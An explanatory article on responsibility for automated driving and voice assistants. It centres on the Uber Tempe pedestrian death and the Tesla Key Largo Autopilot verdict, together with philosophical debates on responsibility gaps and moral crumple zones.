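# Who directs a self-driving car or a voice assistant, and who answers for what it does

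## What it means to direct a machine, and the Tempe crash as a first example

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software can do some or all of the driving. A voice assistant is software, usually in a speaker, phone or dashboard, that turns spoken requests into actions such as playing a song, unlocking a door or placing an order. Google began testing automated cars on public roads in 2009, and Amazon put Alexa into a household speaker in 2014. Both carry out instructions while the person who gave them is doing something else or has left the room. Lawyers, psychologists and philosophers have since argued over who is in charge of such a machine at a given moment, and who should answer for it when it hurts someone.

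The question hardly comes up with an ordinary car, because one person decides to turn left, watches the turn, can brake halfway through it, and gets the ticket or the lawsuit if it goes wrong. That driver has four roles: instructing, supervising, stopping and answering. To instruct a machine is to choose what it should do, and to supervise it is to watch whether it does it properly. Being able to stop it means being able to interrupt it in time to make a difference, which takes more than a stop button. Answering for it can mean explaining what happened, paying for the harm or taking a punishment, and different people may bear those burdens.

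Automation separates the roles. A robotaxi passenger picks the destination, software picks the lane and the speed, and nobody in the car needs to watch the road. The passenger can ask the car to pull over, an employee far away may send it advice when it gets stuck (remote assistance), and the claim for a dented fender goes to the company that runs the fleet. A seven-year-old can ask a smart speaker for a toy, and a parent who was upstairs pays for it. Employers have long answered for errands they did not watch, but the errand boy could share the blame. Nobody can fine software or send it to prison, so a person or company involved has to answer for what it does.

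### Who has to watch the road

Most laws and manufacturers describe automated driving with a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its six levels are easiest to understand by what the human still has to do at each one.

| Level | What the software does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
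| 2 (driver assistance) | Steers, brakes and accelerates | Watch the road throughout and step in unprompted |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Does the whole driving task in set conditions | Stay ready to take over on request; no need to watch the road |
| 4 | Does the whole task in set conditions, and stops safely by itself if it cannot go on | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does the whole task wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

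From Level 3 upwards, the software counts as an automated driving system. The "set conditions" are its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather its makers designed it for. A Level 3 car that is about to leave those conditions issues a transition demand, a signal that the human must take over within a set time. A Level 4 car cannot rely on a human to take over, so it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition, which in practice means a stable stop.

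The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3, because a human must still supervise a Level 2 feature constantly. A person in the driver's seat may not notice the difference, since the car steers itself at both levels. The levels do not measure how capable a car is. A Level 2 feature may handle a whole city while a Level 3 feature works only in slow motorway traffic, and the same car can change level when the driver presses a button or leaves the highway. SAE's scale specifies who supervises the car and, in part, who must be able to stop it, but not who is liable if, for example, a Level 4 car injures a cyclist.

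### From a wake word to somebody's account

A spoken command passes through several programs before the device acts on it. One of them runs on the device all the time. It holds a second or two of sound in memory, compares it with the pattern of the wake word ("Alexa", for example) and produces a score. If the score clears a threshold, the device starts treating speech as a command. A low threshold makes the device respond more often to speech or noise that nobody meant as a command, and a high one makes people repeat themselves. The manufacturer picks the threshold, so it partly decides in advance who can instruct the device.

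The device then usually sends the recording to the company's servers, where speech recognition software computes the most probable words for those sounds. Older assistants match the text to an intent, such as "buy", and fill in its blanks, such as the item (paper towels) and the quantity (one). Newer assistants pass the text to a large language model, which selects from tools the company has connected to it. Finally, the assistant sends a request to a shop, a door lock or a car, using a stored login and stored payment details.

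Those belong to the account holder, who may not be the person who spoke. Speaker recognition can estimate which enrolled member of the household is talking, but a device can carry out many commands without it. The user can't tell a misheard word from a misread intention, because in both cases the wrong item arrives, ordered in the account holder's name.

### How many there are

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, leads the American market in driverless cars. It had roughly 4,000 of them in October 2026. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that the service had reached 14 cities by September. In late October, Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of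 territory in one week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state figures reported in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Hubbard adds that Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. On those miles, nobody is aboard to instruct the car, watch it or stop it. Uber, which once built its own self-driving cars, had autonomous vehicles on its app in seven cities in August. Its chief executive expected as many as 15 by the end of the year and more than $10 billion of investment over the coming years, according to Yildirim (2026), *‘They’ve Had Their Fair Share of Issues’*.

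Driver-assistance systems that need human supervision and voice assistants are far more common than cars that drive themselves unsupervised. Tesla told shareholders in January 2026 that it had about 1.1 million active customers for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), its Level 2 driver-assistance system. Amazon counted more than 600 million Alexa devices worldwide in early 2025, though many homes own several.

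### Gaps, crumple zones and control

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* that the usual way of assigning blame would not work for learning machines. He started from the widely accepted view that a person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she knew enough about what was going on and had some control over it. With an ordinary machine, the maker specifies how it behaves, an operator who follows the manual can rely on that specification, and the maker answers if the machine departs from it. But a machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

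Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, objected in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that nothing in the technology forces this result. People decide what to build, what to release and who answers for it, and a gap will open only if they decide badly. When makers release a machine whose behaviour they cannot predict, they do so knowingly and by choice. The law has dealt with similar cases for centuries. A tiger's owner must pay for the harm it does, even if the particular attack was a surprise. But this reply works better for compensation than for punishment. Under strict liability, somebody can always be made to pay even if nobody was careless, while a criminal conviction normally requires a person who was.

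Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, has nearly the opposite worry. Somebody usually does take the blame after an accident, and it tends to be the human nearest the controls. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's two main cases come from before self-driving cars. In 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had wrong information because the control room had no direct gauge for the reactor's water level, but the press blamed human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The automation handed control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring it, and 228 people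 died. Elish points out that regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that definition the autopilot had not failed, so any failure had to be the pilots'.

She does not claim this always happens. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the story became public only after months of inquiry.

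The word "limited" makes the idea hard to apply, because almost every operator of a complex machine has limited control. A crumple zone exists only where the operator takes more blame than her share of control warrants. Elish offers no way to measure that share, so a negligent operator can be mistaken for a scapegoat.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven approached the problem through design. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) took a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons and gave it two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if a child in the road is a reason to brake, the car must brake. The second, tracing, requires that the system's acts can be traced to at least one human involved in its design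 or use, who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Having a person press a button guarantees neither condition. A bored guard who cannot make sense of the screen has control of little value, and a well-made car might meet both conditions with nobody at the wheel.

But whose reasons should the car track? A passenger late for a flight wants speed, a pedestrian at the kerb wants caution, and the company wants a ride smooth enough that customers come back. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggested in 2020 ordering such reasons by how close they are to the act, from a general plan to the intention of the moment. This helps to describe which reason a car is tracking but does not settle which one it ought to track. Most of the moral judgement in the tracking condition therefore lies in deciding which reasons are "relevant", with little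 argument to support that decision.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9:58 on a Sunday evening in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as a safety driver, a person paid to watch a test vehicle and intervene when necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

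Uber gave nearly all of the instructions. It chose an 11.2-mile loop as the route, capped the speed at 45 mph, and wrote the rules the software used to plan its path. Vasquez engaged the system by pulling up a red knob and pressing a silver button. She last did so 19 minutes and 12 seconds before the crash, and the software drove from then until just before impact.

The car is hard to place on the SAE scale. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, treats it as Level 3 and discusses whether it was Level 4. SAE classifies a system by what its designers intend, and Uber intended this one to do all the driving on mapped routes, which points to Level 4. But Vasquez had the duties of a Level 2 driver. Uber told her to monitor the road, keep her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and step in without being prompted.

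The software had 5.6 seconds to deal with Herzberg. NTSB reconstructed them from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Not moving and travelling along the next lane by turns |
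| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency; braking withheld for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; plan to slow gradually |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so the object again seemed to be standing still. Uber's software also did not assign pedestrians outside crosswalks the goal of crossing the road. It could work out that such a person was crossing only if it tracked her steadily as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and its test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

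That counts against reading the Tempe crash as one of Matthias's responsibility gaps. People at Uber had decided what the software would do when its classification of an object changed, and they could have decided otherwise, even if nobody could have predicted that it would switch between "vehicle" and "bicycle" as it did. The tracking condition describes the failure better. A person in the road is a reason to brake wherever she crosses, but the system didn't respond to that reason until 1.2 seconds before impact, and even then it delayed braking.

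Uber designed the software to wait one second in an emergency, without alerting the driver, because it worried that false alarms would make the car manoeuvre violently. It defined an emergency as any situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. After that second, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, as it was not designed to brake hard only to reduce the speed of impact.

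By a rough calculation, the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph at 7 metres per second squared, but 1.2 seconds before impact it was only about 22 metres from Herzberg. Full permitted braking, applied instantly, would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to around 17 mph. With Uber's cap on how fast braking could build up, the impact speed would have been nearer 35 mph. The one-second delay therefore mattered less on its own than in combination with that cap. After the crash, Uber removed the delay and quadrupled the cap.

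The Volvo also came from the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's setup switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors, but the NTSB also cites track tests by the British group Thatcham Research in which the standard car either missed the dummy or slowed sharply. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's systems on.

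That left Vasquez to stop the car. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond, enough to prevent the crash. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked after the collision. Over the whole trip, she looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road, one lap earlier.

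What she was looking at is still disputed. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB concluded that she had been looking at her personal phone, on which her account was streaming a television show from 9:16 until 9:59. Her lawyers gave a different account in court in 2023, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. They said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program that Uber employees used, on a work phone on her knee. If they were right, her job was part of what distracted her.

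On either account she was failing to supervise, and the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in attention that sets in when people monitor a machine that rarely goes wrong. Researchers studying several industries have found that people monitor machines very poorly, and that they get worse at it as the machines get better. Vasquez had already completed this loop 73 times with the software driving.

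Until the autumn of 2017, Uber guarded against this by putting two people in each car. It then moved to one, which let it run more cars, and gave that person the second employee's note-taking as well. Cameras recorded the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. They found that 18 drivers had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and Uber fired nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez. The division had over 1,000 staff but no safety department or formal safety plan.

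Arizona barely supervised Uber. An order that the governor signed 17 days before the crash required companies to file a written statement only if they tested cars with nobody inside. Uber didn't have to file one for this test because Vasquez was in the car. The state also had no process for checking the statements it received. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application before testing, including a plan for dealing with inattentive safety drivers, and have experts review each application. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to make its voluntary safety self-assessments compulsory.

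In its formal finding, the NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight and the fact that Herzberg crossed where she did while impaired by drugs.

The criminal law distinguished more sharply between Uber and the driver. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. Elish quotes this remark as an early sign of a crumple zone forming. The local prosecutor's office, which had worked with Uber before, passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and returned the question of the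 driver's liability to the local office. Her office gave no further reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, so it is impossible to tell whether the obstacle was the evidence or the law. Polk also asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, because she thought the video of the collision was probably misleading.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation, after which the felony could become a misdemeanour. "The defendant had one job and one job only," the prosecutor told the court, according to LAist. The defence replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee and that a crash was only a matter of time.

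Both statements fit the evidence, which makes Tempe a harder case for Elish's idea than it first appears. Vasquez had the training, time and means to stop the car, so her conviction is not a simple case of blame falling on someone powerless. But it looks out of proportion that Uber, which had removed the second employee, the second braking system and most of the oversight, faced no charge. A Florida jury later divided the blame for a crash at Key Largo between a driver and Tesla. No jury did this for Tempe, because Uber settled quickly with Herzberg's family and Vasquez's plea ended the only prosecution.

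## The Key Largo crash and the dispute over Tesla's product names

In August 2025, six years after the Key Largo crash, a federal jury in Miami divided the blame for it. A Tesla Model S running Autopilot had killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. George McGee, the man in the driver's seat, owned the car and was on his way home from work, whereas Vasquez had been a paid safety driver.

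In 2019, Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which kept the car at a set speed and slowed it behind other traffic, with Autosteer, which kept it in the middle of its lane. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) also makes turns and responds to traffic lights. Both are Level 2 systems, which a human must supervise. McGee testified that he had bought the most advanced package to help with a 100-mile drive, though his car lacked the hardware for any later self-driving software.

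### The last 66 seconds

Judge Beth Bloom set out the facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided which claims and experts the jury would hear. On the night of 25 April 2019, McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road where people often walk and park on the unpaved shoulders. The road meets another at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The cruise control would go no faster than 45 mph there, so McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62. He was on the phone to American Airlines, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Then he dropped the phone and reached to the floor for it.

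| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 66 | The dashboard showed an alert that cruise control would not brake while McGee overrode its speed limit |
| About 11 | The car was 1,000 feet away, with a clear view of the junction |
| About 6 | The car was 525 feet away, the furthest distance its collision warning could monitor |
| 1.65 | Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert |
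| 0 | The car hit the side of a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Benavides Leon and Angulo |

The figures for 11 and 6 seconds are rough and assume a steady 62 mph. The agreed facts also conflict about the last alert, since according to one passage, McGee received none after the first. Whether he received it can hardly have mattered, because he was bent over the floor and could not see the dashboard, and at 62 mph a car travels about 150 feet in 1.65 seconds.

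During the approach, the car's software detected the stop sign, the painted stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not sound an alarm or apply emergency braking, although both functions could work at up to 90 mph. A car braking hard from 62 mph needs very roughly 180 feet to stop, so an early response would have been enough. Tesla said it had designed these functions for a vehicle ahead in the same lane, and that the side of a parked vehicle was a different problem.

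For that last minute, McGee and the software were directing the car together. His foot set the speed, while Autosteer kept the car in a lane that was about to end. Autopilot stays on when the driver presses the accelerator a fifth of the way down, and McGee did not press it further. The two sides never agreed on whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the automatic braking.

On the night of the crash, McGee told the emergency operator and the police that he had dropped his phone and looked down. In later testimony, he accepted that the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop for signs or traffic lights, and that driving safely was his job. But he also said he had thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would keep him in his lane, avoid crashes, and stop for a parked car.

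These beliefs are compatible. Someone can accept responsibility for a task and still expect a machine to catch his mistakes, as drivers do with ordinary emergency braking. If McGee was telling the truth, he had a form of mode confusion, a mistaken belief about what the machine is doing and what it leaves to the user. But he had a reason to want the blame shared, because Benavides Leon's family had sued him too.

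### Two theories of a defective design

Tesla asked Bloom to end the case without a trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused to do so for the main claims because, under Florida law, an injury can have several legal causes, and a jury could reasonably find that Autopilot's design was one of them.

Florida uses two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could foresee. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. Neither test requires a foolproof product, but both cover foreseeable misuse, so a maker cannot avoid liability simply by showing that the driver broke the rules.

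The plaintiffs' first theory was that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver, but the software let McGee use it on Card Sound Road, outside its operational design domain. General Motors already confined its Level 2 system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, and Tesla did not reply.

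Tesla answered that the SAE standard for Level 2 leaves the driver to decide where to use the system. The standard does say this, but describing the driver's duties cannot show that a design is safe when drivers neglect them. Tesla had a better reply on causation, because the plaintiffs' experts admitted that restricting the system to certain roads would not have stopped McGee from pressing the accelerator. But the restriction would have taken away the automatic steering, and a driver who has to steer has a strong reason not to bend down to the floor, though some do anyway.

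The second theory concerned driver monitoring, the sensors and alerts that check whether the human is paying attention. Tesla's system checked for hands on the steering wheel, which are weak evidence of where a driver is looking. By Tesla's own account, McGee was holding the wheel with one hand while he searched for the phone with the other.

A driver who ignored enough warnings got a "strikeout", which disabled Autopilot. McGee got 23 strikeouts in about three months, many less than ten minutes apart, and often turned Autopilot back on during the same trip. On the night of the crash, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more warning would have triggered another strikeout. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

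Alan Moore, one of the plaintiffs' two experts, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements and telling the driver why each time. At McGee's average rate, such a rule would have locked him out after about twelve days of ownership. The other expert, Mary Cummings, thought the remedy in Tesla's December 2023 recall would probably have suspended McGee before the day of the crash. Tesla carried out that recall under pressure from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

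This makes the monitoring theory stronger than the one about roads. A carmaker cannot know in advance which customers will be careless, but Tesla had recorded this driver being careless 23 times. Still, a lockout would have left him with his phone, and both experts conceded that he might have been just as distracted without Autopilot. Cummings had no study showing that drivers reach for dropped things more often when Autopilot is on, and people in ordinary cars also run the stop sign at that junction. Bloom answered that the plaintiffs could get to trial without ruling out with certainty that he would have crashed anyway.

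Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* lists these as the major theories. Tesla's later filings add a third, that the car should have braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. In tests on this point, Tesla's expert ran 2019 cars at night towards the side of a Tahoe at about 60 mph, and the company reported that none could have avoided the crash. Bloom let the jury hear about those tests but excluded others, run in daylight at 25 mph, as too unlike the real event. None of the test cars had its driver-assistance system engaged, so the comparison was fair only if McGee's foot had overridden his car's system.

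### Warnings in a manual that McGee never opened

The failure-to-warn claim depended on which danger Tesla had to warn about. The law requires no warning of an obvious danger, and Tesla said everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision, and that reasonable people could disagree about whether an ordinary person would know this was dangerous.

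She compared McGee to a ship's captain who answers for the voyage but thinks his first mate can handle the vessel. A message that he is in charge would not help such a captain much, because he already knows that and it gives him no reason to doubt the mate.

Tesla's dashboard messages told McGee to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over, but did not mention what might happen if he failed to. Florida courts treat messages that omit the consequences as instructions, not warnings. The manual did warn that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph, and that relying on it could result in death, but McGee had never read the manual. That normally defeats a claim, because better wording cannot help someone who does not read it. Florida law makes an exception when the manufacturer is to blame for the warning going unread, and Cummings testified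 that the electronic manual was hard to access on the touchscreen. Bloom left the question to the jury.

She threw out two other claims. The manufacturing defect claim failed because the plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee's car differed from the one Tesla had meant to build. The negligent misrepresentation claim failed because Florida allows such claims only from people who relied on the false statement themselves, and Benavides Leon and Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car, had not relied on anything Tesla said. Tesla's advertising could therefore be used only as evidence of what drivers would expect and whether the danger was obvious.

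### How the jury divided the blame

On 1 August 2025 the jury found both McGee and Tesla responsible. *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Hanson Bridgett, gives the figures from the verdict form, and the division below is based on its percentages.

| Damages | Total | McGee's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $39.53 million | $19.47 million |
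| Angulo | $70 million | $46.90 million | $23.10 million |
| All compensatory damages | $129 million | $86.43 million | $42.57 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None | $200 million |

Tesla's bill therefore came to $242.57 million, which most reports round to $243 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share under this judgment (The Express Tribune, *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash*, 2025). He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune (2025).

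The jury blamed McGee's carelessness for the crash twice as much as Tesla's conduct, but it found that conduct bad enough to punish. Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, meaning a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The $200 million in punitive damages was about 0.02 percent of Tesla's market value, which was then around $1 trillion.

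Tesla's handling of the crash data may have contributed. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having. Tesla called this an honest mistake. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom sanctioned Tesla in October 2025, after the verdict, for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

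It also mattered that the victims were bystanders. Marquette Law School notes that most people who have died in Autopilot crashes were driving the car, and in most American states a plaintiff who bears most of the fault collects nothing. With the same 67 to 33 split of fault, McGee's family would probably have received nothing from Tesla if he had died instead. A company can therefore owe very large damages or nothing for the same defective design, depending on whether the victim was a bystander or the driver.

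### Tesla's argument that the driver alone was to blame

Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) filed a motion asking Bloom to set it aside. The company argued that McGee had been speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator, and that no car then in existence would have stopped while its driver was pressing the pedal. It wrote that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers." Tesla added that any safety feature may embolden a few careless people while protecting many others, so verdicts like this one will lead companies to leave such features out. It also objected that the jury had awarded Angulo $70 million when his lawyers had asked for $54 million.

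The point about the accelerator deserves weight, because a car that overrides the driver's use of the pedal takes control from the person who is supposed to have it, and the driver is sometimes right. But that point applies only to the theory about automatic braking. A car can refuse to start Autosteer on an unsuitable road, or withhold it from someone with 23 strikeouts, without overriding the driver's use of the pedal. The remark about insurance is legally correct, and no one disputed it. If the jury had treated Tesla as an insurer, it would have held the company liable for the whole loss.

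Tesla asked the court to put all the blame on the driver, McGee, a pattern Elish calls a moral crumple zone. He is a poor example of one, since he had much more control than the operators Elish describes and a clear view of the junction from 1,000 feet. Even the plaintiffs' experts agreed that he was better placed than Tesla to prevent the crash in the last five seconds, but the case against Tesla concerned the three months before the crash.

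Bloom denied the motion on 20 February 2026. She found that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama (case No. 26-10858).

On 9 July 2026 several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla. The attorneys general of three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which two insurance and tort-reform groups and an internet trade association joined, made the most detailed argument about innovation. It argued that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety technology without adding several more. It also argued that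 ordinary buyers in 2019 did not expect a car to restrict where they used such a system or to watch them with a camera, and that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for no reason and be hit from behind.

False braking is a real problem, and Uber's fear of it shaped the software that failed at Tempe. But it is the only such trade-off that the Chamber describes in any detail, and it again belongs to the braking theory. Limiting which roads Autopilot works on also makes it less useful to people who would have used it carefully. That limit would make people less safe only if Autopilot prevents more crashes on the excluded roads than it causes, and the trial did not settle whether it does.

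The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, confined its brief to punitive damages, where Tesla's appeal looks strongest. The whole case rests on strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, but punitive damages require fault close to that of manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow punitive damages in another Autopilot case, citing evidence that the system was state of the art and met industry standards. The foundation considers the facts materially similar, and Tesla argues that a federal court applying Florida law must reach the same result.

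If the judges allow any punitive damages, they must also decide how to apply Florida's cap, which is normally three times the compensatory damages. Tesla and the three states want the cap based only on Tesla's share of those damages, which would limit the punitive award to about $128 million, a cut of $72 million. If the cap is based on the full $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the award would stand. The foundation argues that the Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than the compensatory damages in this case, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $85 million.

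The appeal was still pending when these briefs came in. A bill in the Florida Senate would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

### What owners hear from Tesla

McGee said that his ideas about Autopilot came from information on the car and probably from online videos, including one of Tesla drivers with their hands off the wheel. Before he bought the car, Tesla had stated in a partly staged film that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had said in 2016 that the car would brake for anything dense in its path, even an alien spaceship. Two days before the crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less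 safe.

There is no evidence that McGee saw the film, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy. But the statements were relevant to whether an ordinary buyer would find it obvious that Autopilot might not brake. According to Hanson Bridgett, Bloom criticised the plaintiffs' lawyers for quoting Musk misleadingly out of context.

NHTSA concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggested that the driver was not in control, and observed that other companies generally used more cautious words such as "assist". The trial evidence on this was thin. Cummings admitted that she had no data showing that the name confused users. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7 percent) thought the car could drive itself, which the District Court described as a significant number of consumers. That is a lot of people on the road if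 the figure holds for owners, but it does not show that the ordinary consumer believed this. The result also does not cover McGee's mistake, because he knew that the car could not drive itself but thought it would stop for a parked car.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers, could challenge the names without explaining any particular crash. In 2022 it accused Tesla of deceptive advertising over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's finding against the company and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend the licence. A regulator can in this way protect people like Benavides Leon and Angulo, who had no claim of their own over what Tesla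 told its customers, but it cannot compensate them.

In October 2026 Tesla changed the name of Full Self-Driving in Europe to "Tesla Assisted Driving". The new name is close to wording NHTSA had noted Tesla's competitors using, and it makes it fairly clear that the owner is still driving. Britain has passed a law limiting the terms companies may use to market driver assistance.

But a company can also make an impression with a picture. In November 2026 Tesla ran an advertisement that showed a 93-year-old driver and included fine print. Bloom's ruling on the owner's manual concerned product warnings, not advertisements, but she held that an adequately worded warning may still fail because of where the company puts it. Fine print has the same weakness, since the people who most need to read it are likely to remember only the driver.

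### Do names change what people think they may do?

In *What's in a Name?* (2020), Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five Level 2 systems. He gave them the product names but not the carmakers, and asked what they thought would be safe to do while using each system. Forty-eight percent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with no more than 33 percent for any other system. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, about twice the share for the other systems.

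The name Autopilot is therefore associated with a looser idea of what the driver must do, which is the kind of evidence Cummings lacked. But the word alone may not be responsible. Autopilot was by far the best known of the five names, and many respondents must have recognised it as Tesla's and remembered what they had read about it. Most respondents also had no such car. Owners may come to understand the driver's job better by using one, or they may learn to trust the car too much.

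In 2020, researchers for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American motoring charity, used invented names so that the fame of a real one would not affect their results. They introduced the same system to one group of drivers as "AutonoDrive" and to another as "DriveAssist". The first group was more confident in what the system could do and more willing to do other things while using it. But the researchers had also stressed the system's abilities to the first group and its limits to the second. Their result therefore reflects the whole sales message, which is closer to what a buyer encounters than a name alone.

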